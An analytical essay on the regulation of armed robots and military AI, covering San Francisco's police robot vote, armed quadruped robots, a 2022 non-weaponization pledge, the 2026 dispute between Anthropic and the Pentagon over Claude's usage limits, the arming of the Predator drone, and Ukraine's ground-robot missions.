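San Francisco's police had 17 ground robots, 12 of them working, for inspecting suspected bombs and looking into dangerous rooms. A 2021 California law requires police to get elected officials' approval for their policies on military-style equipment, including robots. The city therefore had to decide in advance whether police could use robots for force, a decision Dallas had made in one night.

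Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence to the draft policy that barred the use of robots for force against anyone. The police removed it. Their version allowed deadly force by robot if lives were in imminent danger and the danger outweighed any other option. On 29 November 2022 the board approved this by eight votes to three, after an amendment that let only a few senior commanders give the order. The police said they had no plans to mount guns on robots but might send one in with explosives. Protests followed, and a week later the board temporarily banned the deadly use of robots and sent the question back to a committee.

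San Francisco's ban is a simple task standard that forbids one task and still allows bomb disposal. The vote did not change the robots, which can still carry an explosive charge, so in an emergency like the one in Dallas the ban would work only if commanders obeyed it. Commanders who disobeyed would still be breaking a known rule, which was not true of Brown.

### Rifles on four-legged robots

The Philadelphia company Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. The US Air Force adopted it to patrol the perimeter of Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. In October 2021 another company, SWORD International, exhibited a Vision 60 with a rifle on its back at an army trade show in Washington. The rifle was a separate product from the vehicle, like the Wolly module on Ukrainian robots.

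A remote operator was meant to fire the rifle. Ghost's chief executive at the time, Jiren Parikh, said that his company didn't make the weapon and wouldn't dictate to governments how they used its robots, but that it sold only to the United States and its allies. No special rule followed, and the Pentagon's directive doesn't require senior review if a person selects every target. In 2024 the US Army tested a Vision 60 with a gun turret in Saudi Arabia as a defence against drones.

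In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog armed with an automatic rifle at a joint exercise with Cambodia. The robot looked like a model from Unitree, a company in Hangzhou that sells four-legged robots to researchers, businesses and hobbyists, some of them for a few thousand dollars. Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military. The denial could be true even if the robot was a Unitree, because a military unit could buy one through a reseller. The footage showed soldiers operating the robot remotely, but a few minutes of television can't establish how the gun would find its targets in a war. China did not follow the exercise with a public rule on arming such robots.

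The US Marine Corps had tried something similar in 2023, when it mounted a training version of an anti-tank rocket launcher on what appeared to be a small Unitree robot. If both identifications are right, two rival armed forces put weapons on the same company's robots within a year, apparently without asking the company.

### The pledge and its six signatories

In October 2022 Unitree joined Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics in an open letter pledging not to weaponize their general-purpose robots (machines sold for many kinds of work) or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. The signatories, which did not include Ghost Robotics, said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and look into technical features that might reduce the risk. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence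 and policing.

| Signatory | Main product | Record since the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics | Spot, a four-legged inspection robot | Bans weapons in its terms of sale and backed a state bill against armed robots |
| Unitree | Low-cost four-legged and humanoid robots | Robots that looked like its models carried weapons in American and Chinese hands |
| Agility Robotics | Digit, a humanoid robot for warehouses | Has kept to warehouse and factory work |
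| ANYbotics | ANYmal, a four-legged robot for industrial inspection | Has kept to industrial inspection |
| Clearpath Robotics | Wheeled robots for research | Rockwell Automation, an American industrial company, bought it in 2023 |
| Open Robotics | ROS, free software for building robots | Alphabet, Google's parent, bought its commercial arm in December 2022; ROS remains free for anyone to use |

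None of the armed robots described here came from Agility, ANYbotics or Clearpath. This is only mild evidence that the pledge works, because a warehouse humanoid is expensive and poorly suited to carrying a gun, and few armies would have wanted one even without the pledge.

Unitree's record doesn't prove that it broke its pledge not to arm robots or help others arm them, because a soldier can mount a weapon on a robot without the company's help. Boston Dynamics had faced the same problem before it signed the same pledge. In 2021 an art collective called MSCHF bought a Spot, mounted a paintball gun on it and let people fire it over the internet. Boston Dynamics condemned the stunt but didn't prevent it. That same year, French officer cadets used a Spot in a combat exercise. The robot had come from a distributor, and Boston Dynamics said it hadn't known the details.

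The pledge suits Open Robotics least of all, because the organisation can keep it to the letter while someone else uses its code to steer an armed robot. Its Robot Operating System (ROS) gives engineers ready-made software for tasks such as mapping and navigation, under licences that allow any use. Military developers have their own version, ROS-M. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, cite ROS as civilian software that now supports military robots. They call self-regulation such as the pledge "very narrow in scope".

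### What the rules attach to

In the United States, the strictest rule covers only aircraft. In 2015, a teenager in Connecticut posted videos of home-made drones carrying a handgun and a flamethrower. Three years later, Congress banned anyone from flying a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without the aviation regulator's permission. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $25,000. The ban applies whatever the purpose of the flight, even to a stunt over an empty field.

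North Dakota passed a law in 2015 that bans lethal weapons on police drones but not less lethal ones such as tear gas. Massachusetts legislators filed a bill in 2023, with support from Boston Dynamics, and refiled it in 2025. It would ban making, selling or operating a robot or drone with a mounted weapon, and using any robot to threaten or physically restrain people. It would exempt the armed forces and their contractors. Police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives or to destroy property during a deadly threat, but apparently not to kill a gunman, as Dallas police did.

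| Rule | What it attaches to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Federal drone ban | Installed equipment | Every ground robot |
| North Dakota's law | The user (police) and installed equipment | Less lethal weapons |
| Massachusetts bill | Installed equipment, plus the tasks of threatening and restraining; exempts some users | Military robots |
| California's equipment law | The user (police), who must get each policy approved | Any fixed limit on force |
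| San Francisco's ban | The task of using deadly force, by one user | What the robots can do |
| Boston Dynamics' terms | Task and installed equipment, by contract with the buyer | Later owners who never agreed to them |
| Ghost Robotics' sales policy | The user | What approved governments do with the robots |

None of these rules treats a robot as a weapon merely because someone could bolt a rifle to it. No legislature has proposed such a rule, presumably because farmers and factory owners would object. The laws on civilian machines can ban armed robots outright and exempt the army, so they leave open the hardest question, which is how much control a person should have over an armed robot. An army needs an answer to that question, and the only other party that might supply one is the company that sells the army the machine or the software.

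### Claude and the Pentagon

A limit on how software may be used was tested in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, since 2024. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The South Korean outlet iNews24, citing the BBC, reported that Claude also sorted and analysed information in Maven, a military data platform run by the company Palantir. A model that can summarise reports and draft plans can help plan an ammunition delivery or an air strike without being modified.

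Anthropic's terms for Claude allowed a wide range of military tasks, including offensive cyber operations, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and what the company called lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for all lawful uses. The company gave up most of them but kept those two exclusions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

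Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not companies, makes military decisions, and he called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital. He objected to fully autonomous ones because, he said, today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on their reliability. He also said the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. In a television interview reported by PPC Land, he said Anthropic already supported about 98 to 99 percent of potential uses.

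Hegseth replied that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On 27 February he announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

Both the Pentagon and Anthropic had serious arguments. A commander can't interrupt a battle to ask a supplier's permission, and Under Secretary Emil Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. On Anthropic's side, American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them, so a promise to stay within the law would have replaced a fixed limit with one that the customer largely controlled. Amodei's percentage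 doesn't help either side much because, as with Ukraine's ground robots, the dispute is about the few remaining uses.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the disputed limits as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model after handing it over. A monitoring tool on the government version scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If an officer had used Claude in an autonomous weapon, the company would have learned of it only if someone told it.

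Anthropic won on most of its claims in that order, dated 27 August. The court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused a 2010 law meant for risks such as sabotage. It noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally applied the label, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". But it accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

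A month later the government won in a different court under a different law. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one, under a 2018 act on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, both judges in the majority had focused on how unpredictable AI models are. One of them called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a weak reason for excluding only one company, because the government had conceded in the other case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than similar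 models.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The technology trade group CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now can't be sure what counts as a supply chain risk. The court had not decided by 20 November. Writing that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

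By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI, iNews24 reported. It said the phase-out took about two months longer than planned because the model was built into so many systems. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). The delay suggests the change was less smooth than he described, and Palantir has an interest in reassuring its largest customers.

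Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Hegseth had told the company in February that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. As long as that is true, an army refused by one seller can buy software for the same use from another. The Pentagon's response applied to Anthropic as a supplier, regardless of the task, so Claude had to be removed from logistics programs as well as programs connected to weapons.

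### Open robotics and lessons from biology

Developers of open-source software may have no customer to lose, because anyone can download it. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist, and Vincent Boulanin, an arms-control researcher, published a paper on this in January 2026. They value openness because it speeds up research and lets people check results, but it also saves work for anyone who wants a weapon. Besides ROS, they point to Betaflight, free flight-control software that Ukrainian manufacturers use in attack drones, and to free drone software that the Islamic State used to get around no-fly zones. They add that military use isn't always misuse, and Ukraine's defence is an obvious example.

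Some researchers think robotics is behind other fields in guarding against misuse. Governments strictly regulate nuclear and some biological research. The main preprint servers for biology and medicine, where scientists post papers before formal review, screen submissions for dangerous content, but the server that roboticists use does not. Companies that make DNA to order ask customers to identify themselves and state their purpose. Some AI developers have released models in stages to watch for misuse. Researchers who found that drug-discovery software could also design poisons left out the most dangerous details when they published.

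From these examples, Righetti and Boulanin conclude that openness is a matter of degree. A laboratory can publish a paper but restrict the code, or release a version with fewer functions. To decide how much to release, it would score the likelihood and severity of misuse from 1 to 3 each, then multiply the two scores. Mature flight-control software might score 3 for both, giving 9, which calls for drastic action. A surgical robot's software might score 1 for likelihood and 2 for severity, giving 2. The risk bands are rough, and the paper labels a score of 3 medium in one place and low in another.

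Their proposals fall under four headings:

- **Education:** courses in robotics would cover dual use alongside the engineering, starting with training for the teachers.
- **Risk assessment:** funders could require it, journals could review it and professional societies could give awards for it.
- **Restricting high-risk material:** the field would agree on risk levels, screen papers and ask people to identify themselves before downloading some code. A professional body would also keep a record of real cases of misuse.
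- **Red lines:** roboticists would agree on unacceptable uses and write them into licences, so that they could revoke access, refuse updates or sue.

The comparison with biology is weakest on control of access, which is where it matters most. A DNA company can check its customers because each one needs a physical product from it, but once a program leaks, anyone can copy it. Righetti and Boulanin themselves observe that almost any motivated group can build an armed drone from free designs and shop-bought parts, whereas few can build a nuclear weapon. That makes the risk more urgent but also makes restricting access to the code less useful. The usual definition of open-source software also doesn't allow a ban on any field of use, so software with a licence against weapons use would not be open source, and many developers would avoid it.

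Keeping a record of misuse looks like the best of the proposals. It restricts nobody, and outsiders now get much of what they know about armed civilian robots from trade shows, state television and videos that the people who armed them chose to post. Education is cheap, but it's hard to know how much it would influence a company with a large military order.

### Enforcing a limit after the sale

To enforce a limit, a seller has to learn that a customer has broken it and be able to make them stop. Boston Dynamics has some power over customers who arm its Spot robot, because it can void the robot's warranty and refuse to update, repair or replace it. An inspection company that expects to use its robot for years would take this seriously. An army at war might not, since it loses robots quickly anyway and doesn't need a warranty for those it plans to blow up.

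A manufacturer's refusal to sell to armies works only if nobody resells its products. In April 2022 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine, but soldiers on both sides kept flying its drones in large numbers. Suing an army is no better an option, since a robot company in Hangzhou would find it difficult to sue the Chinese army, and one in Philadelphia would have to sue the American army, its best customer.

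A seller has much more control over how a product is used if the product needs the seller's service every day. SpaceX's Starlink satellites carry the control links of many Ukrainian drones and robots. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that it had never meant Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to stop Ukrainian forces from using it to control drones. SpaceX could do this without sending anyone to Ukraine, but many Ukrainian drones went on using Starlink. A stricter cut-off might have stranded patients, because SpaceX can't easily tell whether a link controls a robot carrying a stretcher or one carrying a bomb.

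Armies have good reason to fear a seller's power to disable its product remotely. The Pentagon complained, among other things, that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. Anthropic answered that it had no means of doing so, and nobody rebutted its evidence. That answer helped it in court, but it also meant that Anthropic couldn't have enforced its limits. A seller that can switch off a product when a customer misuses it can also switch it off by mistake, under pressure from another government or after a hacker breaks in. A careful army will therefore avoid products whose sellers can enforce limits remotely, or will demand that the sellers give up that power.

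Sellers still have considerable influence over civilian customers and over armies that want to keep buying from them. They can also leave out the parts that make a product easy to arm. This requires no policing after the sale, though a workshop can often add the parts back. But if a company sells an army a complete product, has no service it can withdraw and cannot see how soldiers use the product, it has to rely on the army's promises about its use.

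## Whether benign deployments lead to armed ones

A seller that can't hold an army to its promises might refuse to sell it any robots, even for carrying stretchers, and a legislator might refuse to fund them. Their reason would be capability creep, in which people accept a machine for harmless work and gradually start using it for dangerous work without a new decision of equal weight. If they are right, a task standard puts the lightest rules on the missions where the problem begins. But withholding supply robots would lead to deaths and prevent very little if they are wrong.

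The argument has four premises:

1. Benign missions build software, data, trained operators and supply chains.
2. These make armed use cheaper.
3. When armed use becomes cheaper, it becomes more likely.
4. Habits of control that people form on benign missions carry over to armed ones.

The premises about cost support the conclusion that there will be more armed robots, and the premise about habits supports the conclusion that people will control them less carefully. Either conclusion could be true without the other.

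Suppose the brigade has sent its robot to the dugout 200 times. The drivers know the ground, the mechanics have spare tracks, and the camera has recorded weeks of video that a software company could use to train a program to recognise people. If somebody then proposes adding a machine gun, much of the preparation is already done. At DevDroid's prices, arming the robot would cost about $20,000, compared with $50,000 for a new armed one. The brigade would save less than the difference, because it would need another way to deliver its water.

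A tired soldier who supervises many supply runs may come to trust the software's warnings about people ahead. If he later becomes a gunner, he may trust the software just as readily when it marks a figure as an enemy.

### Creep, coincidence and planning

An army that arms its robots after using them for supply hasn't necessarily armed them because of the supply work. It may have started with supply because that was easier, and would have added guns just as soon without it. Or it may have planned both uses when it bought the robots. It is a case of creep only if the supply work made adding guns more likely and nobody properly decided to add them.

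The law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops studied a related idea, function creep, which usually concerns databases and surveillance. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does, according to an abstract reproduced by The Living Library. On this definition, a new use counts as function creep only if it changes the system's character, and does so too quietly for people to debate it as they otherwise would have. New software on a supply robot's chip fits the definition much better than a gun mounted on the robot, which is certainly a change of character but is hard to miss.

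An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people are wrong to treat function creep as an exception, and anyone who builds such a system should expect it to be repurposed. This fits Ukraine's ground robots, which their makers advertise for several jobs. But if everyone expects the new use, "creep" is a poor word for it, and the complaint should be that officials approved a versatile machine while considering only one of its uses.

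The argument from creep is also a slippery-slope argument. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has described "cost-lowering" slopes, on which a first step makes a second one cheap enough to take. For example, a city that has paid for street cameras can add face recognition for much less than a city that has none. This can happen without confusion or bad faith, but the argument works only if every premise is true. If the doubts are independent, someone who is 80 percent sure of each of the three premises about cost should be only 51 percent sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

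In Ukraine, the move from supply to guns looks planned. In February 2025 the defence ministry said that the military was forming units for ground robots, which soldiers were already using for logistics, fire strikes and evacuation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s 25th Airborne Brigade moves ground robots from testing to combat* (2026). But planning to mount guns does not mean planning to let software choose the targets. Software could still take over that choice gradually, through small improvements to aiming aids.

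### How the Predator got its missiles

The American Predator drone is the best-documented case of a benign platform that became a weapon. In 1993 the Pentagon official John Deutch asked for a drone that could carry 400 to 500 pounds of sensors and stay over a target area for at least 24 hours, because American forces needed to find Serb artillery in Bosnia. The Pentagon bought the Predator in 1994 as an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, according to the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a collection of documents that the journalist Richard Whittle gathered for a book.

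The Predator drone took its first step towards becoming a weapon in April 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo. The Air Force gave its Big Safari technical office three weeks to fit the drone with a laser designator, according to a review of Whittle's history from the Mitchell Institute (2022). A designator marks a target with a beam so that a bomb from another aircraft can home in on it. The Predator now helped to determine what was hit, though it still applied no force itself.

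On 1 May 2000 General John Jumper, who led Air Combat Command, announced that he would arm the Predator. Pilots over Kosovo had struggled to hit moving targets, and he called a weapon "the next logical step". Big Safari chose the Hellfire, a 98-pound anti-tank missile that the Army already had in large numbers. Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator* puts the first estimate for fitting it at $485,000, though Jumper eventually provided $3 million. The manufacturer had to strengthen the wings. Engineers also had to weaken the spring that held each missile on its rail, because its full 600 pounds of resistance might have torn a wing off during launch.

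These sums were tiny by Pentagon standards. The US Army had earlier spent $1.2 billion over 14 years on the Aquila, a drone for spotting artillery targets, without getting it to fly properly. Building a drone that worked was the expensive part, and the reconnaissance programme had already paid for that.

The State Department's general counsel then concluded that an armed Predator would be a ground-launched cruise missile, which the INF Treaty banned. An Air Force officer warned in September 2000 that this could be a "serious setback" for the Predator and for later combat drones. The legal objection delayed the first armed flight tests, which had been planned for 17 November, FlightGlobal reported.

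Richard Clarke, a White House official who had worked at the State Department when the treaty was negotiated, pointed out that a cruise missile has a warhead, whereas the Predator was only a platform, with landing gear and designed to return. On 21 December the Pentagon certified that the tests complied with the treaty. Its written reasons were still classified in 2014. On Clarke's reasoning, hanging missiles under the wings didn't change what the aircraft was. Anyone who wants to arm a platform that others accepted unarmed could use the same argument.

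Unarmed Predators had been searching Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden. Twice in autumn 2000 their crews thought they had found him, but the authorities couldn't organise a strike in time. By July 2001 the White House wanted drones "capable of being armed" in Afghanistan by 1 September. That July the Air Force wrote to ten members of Congress about moving $2.275 million to modify two more Predators and develop tactics for firing weapons from drones. The letters left out the real purpose, a possible mission to kill bin Laden. After the attacks of 11 September, armed Predators flew over Afghanistan, and one of them carried out the first lethal strike by a Predator.

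The Predator's history strongly supports the premises about cost. The aircraft already existed, and the core of the team that flew it armed in 2001, including its commander, had flown it unarmed the year before. The four premises leave out that the reconnaissance flights also gave officials a new reason to want a weapon, since crews who can see a target but can't hit it will ask to be armed.

The history is much weaker evidence of creep in the full sense. Jumper made a dated, public decision, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Whittle's history credits the armed Predator mainly to him. Lawyers from two departments argued for months about how a missile treaty applied to it. Congress had to approve the programme, although it later received a misleading account of what the extra money was for. Nobody seems to have reviewed with equal care whether killing people by remote control from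 another continent needed new rules.

The United States would most likely have developed armed drones without the Predator, though some years later and at greater cost. The Navy's DASH drone helicopter carried torpedoes and nuclear depth bombs before the programme ended in 1971, and that December the Air Force fired a Maverick missile from a modified target drone. The X-45A flew in tests between 2002 and 2005 and was then retired. The National Security Archive calls it the first American drone designed from the start to carry weapons, though the older DASH helicopter seems to have a better claim to that title. None of these aircraft used its weapons in combat. The demand for armed drones existed before the Predator, but the Predator, originally a reconnaissance aircraft, was the first to meet it.

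After Predator strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, raised the possibility that other countries or terrorist groups might copy the Americans and arm their own drones. If they did, the American example would be as much a cause as their own reconnaissance flights.

### Six seconds to say no

The Predator's history can't be used to test the premise about habits of control, because a person still fired each missile. The most detailed evidence on how control shrinks comes from air-defence systems, which use radar to find incoming aircraft and missiles and shoot them down. Most can run either with an operator approving each launch or in an automatic mode that the operator only supervises.

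Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. These included short-range guns and missiles that protect ships and bases, systems that defend a wider area, and interceptors for ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded upgrades, automatic functions and, where they could find the data, how quickly it can respond and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough measures of how much the machine does. They also looked closely at four systems involved in disasters. Three shot down airliners (Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines MH17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020), and the fourth, the American Patriot, hit friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

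Several of the short-range systems reportedly go from detecting a target to firing at it in about six seconds. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. As engineers automated more tasks, operators went from controlling the systems to supervising them. The operators had little to do for long periods and then had to judge a complex situation almost instantly. Bode and Watts call these roles "minimal but impossibly complex".

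Bode and Watts argue that this happened through many small upgrades, without any government announcing that six seconds of human attention was enough. Armies got used to it, and their practice set an unwritten standard for acceptable control. This closely resembles Koops's quiet transformation. If Bode and Watts are right, diplomats who negotiate over "meaningful human control" may find that the phrase already has a weak meaning because of how existing weapons are used.

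Bode and Watts's evidence has several limits, most of which they acknowledge. Much of it comes from manufacturers' marketing, and armies keep many capabilities secret. Companies use the word "autonomous" in different ways. A system may also have an automatic mode that its users' orders forbid, and those orders are rarely public. Bode and Watts therefore describe their entries as indicative rather than definite. Their close studies are all of failures, and nobody keeps a list of airliners that crews nearly shot down, so the studies can't show how often operators stopped a mistaken attack.

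The bigger problem for the creep argument is that air-defence systems were weapons from the beginning. The study is good evidence that control can erode while people use a weapon, but not that habits carry over from rescue or supply. Control eroded in air defence because missiles arrive faster than people can think, so engineers automated the response, and delivering water doesn't create the same pressure.

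Bode (2025) later extended the argument, in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, to loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target, and to software that helps officers choose targets. She found that most loitering munitions seem to have a latent ability to attack without a person's approval, and she suggests that armies with this ability may eventually use it. That is plausible, but her main example is the disputed use of the Kargu-2 in Libya, so her suggestion is still more a prediction than a finding.

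Bode's work on decision-support software is more relevant to shared platforms, because such software can do many military jobs. She points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. A supply crew could plausibly pick up that bias from software that is nearly always right about obstacles. But she examined only software connected with targeting, so her work doesn't show that this happens to supply crews.

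### The combat share in Ukraine

If supply missions lead to combat missions, one might expect the share of combat missions to rise as Ukraine's robot fleet grows. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this, since the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine doesn't report combat missions separately in its totals. Sources also describe the totals inconsistently. Euromaidan Press cites the ministry for a count of more than 9,000 "combat and logistical" missions in March 2026, but the ministry's own figure for that month, 9,072, covers logistics and evacuation.

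The monthly total has certainly grown. *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) gives 2,931 missions for November 2025, from the government programme Brave1. The ministry counted 31,398 in October 2026, nearly eleven times as many. The two sources differ by only 16 missions for January, so they are probably comparable.

The figures on the mix of missions don't fit together well. Supply and evacuation made up 47 percent of missions army-wide in 2025 and 95 percent in the 3rd Assault Brigade in 2026, but the difference may not show a shift toward peaceful use. In July 2025 an officer of the brigade claimed that it had 50 to 60 percent of all the robots in Ukraine's forces, according to Media Center Ukraine's *3rd Assault Brigade accounts for 50-60% of all robotic systems* (2025). If the brigade also ran half of all missions that year, and 95 percent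 of its missions were supply or evacuation, these would make up 47.5 percent of the national total, leaving no supply or evacuation missions for any other unit. Either the brigade used its robots very differently in 2025, or the officers were counting different things.

Reports from autumn 2026 suggest that combat makes up a small share of Ukraine's robot missions, but that attacks are increasing. If the "dozens" of assaults that UNITED24 Media reported in September numbered 60, they would equal about 0.2 percent of August's supply and evacuation missions. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that 28 armed robots attacked near Lyman in late October and that Russian drones defeated them. Ганжа (2026), in *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів*, cites the military analyst Ulrike Franke, who says that Ukraine still uses its robots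 mainly to carry cargo and to bring back the wounded and the dead. That article's headline describes some robots as attacking "independently", but the text describes an attack without infantry, which is not the same as an attack without operators.

Even a good series would be hard to interpret:

- If the share stayed flat at the 3rd Assault Brigade's 2 percent, armed missions would have risen from about 59 in November 2025 to about 628 in October 2026. That is what creep predicts if supply work breeds armed work in proportion. It is also what would happen if the army simply bought more of every kind of robot.
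- A rising share would fit creep better, but a shortage of infantry or a fall in the price of turrets could produce it too.
- A falling share wouldn't refute creep, because the number of armed missions could still be growing faster than it would have without the supply fleet.

The order of events in Ukraine counts against a simple progression from supply robots to armed ones. Ukraine carried out its first documented all-robot assault in December 2024, according to the Lowy Institute. That was almost a year before supply missions reached 3,000 a month. The army was already experimenting with armed robots while its supply fleet was small.

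The unit that has gone furthest with armed robots is also ambiguous evidence of whether supply robots lead to armed ones. NC13 specialises in the combat use of ground robots and belongs to the Third Army Corps, which the army built around the 3rd Assault Brigade. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes near-daily operations using robots that carry machine guns or 20 kilograms of explosives. In the unit's workshop, one machine had a fire hose and another a rack for rocket launchers. The 3rd Assault Brigade has the most experience of supply robots, and its corps formed a leading combat unit, as the premises about skills and cost would predict. But the corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, wants robots to replace about a third of his frontline troops by the end of the year, and a commander with that aim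 would probably have pushed for both supply robots and armed ones.

### Armies that start with the weapon

Armies often build robots as weapons from the start. In the Second World War, Germany made thousands of Goliaths, small tracked vehicles that soldiers steered to a target by cable and blew up. They had not been used to carry supplies first. The Predator drone took its name from an earlier weapon, a self-destroying drone that its manufacturer, General Atomics, showed at an air show in 1988 and then abandoned.

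This is a strong objection to the claim that benign use is necessary for armed use, but few critics need that claim, since they can argue that benign use makes armed robots cheaper and more common. The objection does show that refusal has limits, because a state that kept supply robots out of its army would still face enemies who had built armed ones. The Lowy Institute reported that Russia is working on ground robots that carry and launch small attack drones.

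Supply work may also divert effort from weapons. Bidochko argues that Ukraine's fleet mostly takes over labour rather than making the army more lethal. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later, and a fully loaded robot has no room for a turret. Units also earn points for supply and evacuation, which encourages them to use robots for that work. By mid-2026 units had ordered almost 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth of ground robots through the points scheme, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026).

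In the short run, supply and combat compete for the same robots. Over several years, supply work could instead help combat use, because orders for supply robots also pay for factories and train mechanics. If the war ended and supply missions fell sharply, Ukraine would have tens of thousands of robots, many skilled operators and much less cargo. That would be a better test of whether supply deployments lead to armed ones than anything that has happened during the war.

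### The price of refusing

Refusing to use benign robots would lead to immediate deaths. An officer in one Ukrainian brigade told the Kyiv Post that robots evacuate about 80 percent of its soldiers hit in combat. Without the robots, those soldiers would have to wait, walk or depend on human rescuers, and some soldiers and rescuers would die.

The harm from creep toward armed use is less certain and comes later, but it still matters. Suppose a supply fleet saves 100 lives a year, and critics think there is a 10 percent chance that it leads to badly controlled weapons that wouldn't otherwise exist. Those weapons would have to kill more than 1,000 people for each year of the fleet's operation before refusing to deploy it would save lives overall. These numbers are invented, and someone who fears a worldwide spread of weapons that choose their own targets might well accept a figure that high.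 But critics still have a lot to prove, particularly if a less drastic measure, such as a check before anyone mounts a gun, would remove much of the risk.

Experience on benign missions can also make armed robots safer. Euromaidan Press found that the 25th Airborne Brigade's robot company gives its soldiers a way to test machines and report problems. If a fault in the radio link appears once in every 1,000 missions, an army that runs 9,072 supply missions in a month is almost certain to see it, while an army that runs only 50 armed missions has about a 5 percent chance. It is also much safer to discover that a robot sometimes ignores its stop command on a supply mission than on an armed one.

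Experience with unarmed missions helps with the parts that armed missions also use, such as brakes, batteries and communication links, but not with choosing targets. Critics worry about misplaced trust, and after 100,000 successful deliveries officers may trust the whole robot, including its untested targeting software.

### How to tell creep from parallel development

The alternative to creep is parallel development, in which supply robots and armed robots both spread because of drones, cheap parts and a shortage of soldiers, and neither causes the other. The two explanations predict different things:

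| What to look at | Creep predicts | Parallel development predicts |
|---|---|---|
| When units start armed missions | Sooner in units with more supply experience, even with similar commanders and fighting | No link with supply experience once other differences are taken into account |
| Where armed robots come from | Mostly conversions of robots that units already had | Mostly machines bought for combat |
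| Who operates them | Mostly former supply drivers | Mostly infantry or drone pilots |
| What happens when supply robots arrive late | Armed missions are also delayed | Armed missions go ahead on time |
| Who decided to arm them | Nobody can name the decision | A dated order or purchase |

Ukraine could make this comparison between units. The number of units using ground robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026 (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). If some of the new units received their robots late for reasons unrelated to the fighting, such as a factory delay, researchers could compare them with similar units that received theirs on time. Delta already holds the supply records, but the army would have to record armed missions just as carefully and let someone outside the units examine those records.

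Habits of control need a different test, and an army could run it on a simulator. One group of soldiers would supervise 50 supply runs with software that nearly always identifies people and obstacles correctly. Another group would spend the same time driving without it. Both would then work as gunners with an aiming aid that sometimes outlines a civilian. If the soldiers from the supply runs accepted more of the wrong outlines than the drivers did, that would be the first direct support for the premise about habits. If they accepted fewer, perhaps because they had learned where such software fails, supply work would be good training for gunners.

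## Setting control at the change of mission

A supply robot drifts into armed use most easily when nobody can identify the decision to arm it. An army could prevent this by requiring a named person to decide each time whether a robot may switch from carrying stretchers to carrying a gun. That requirement is the main part of a third answer, which combines parts of the task standard and the capability standard.

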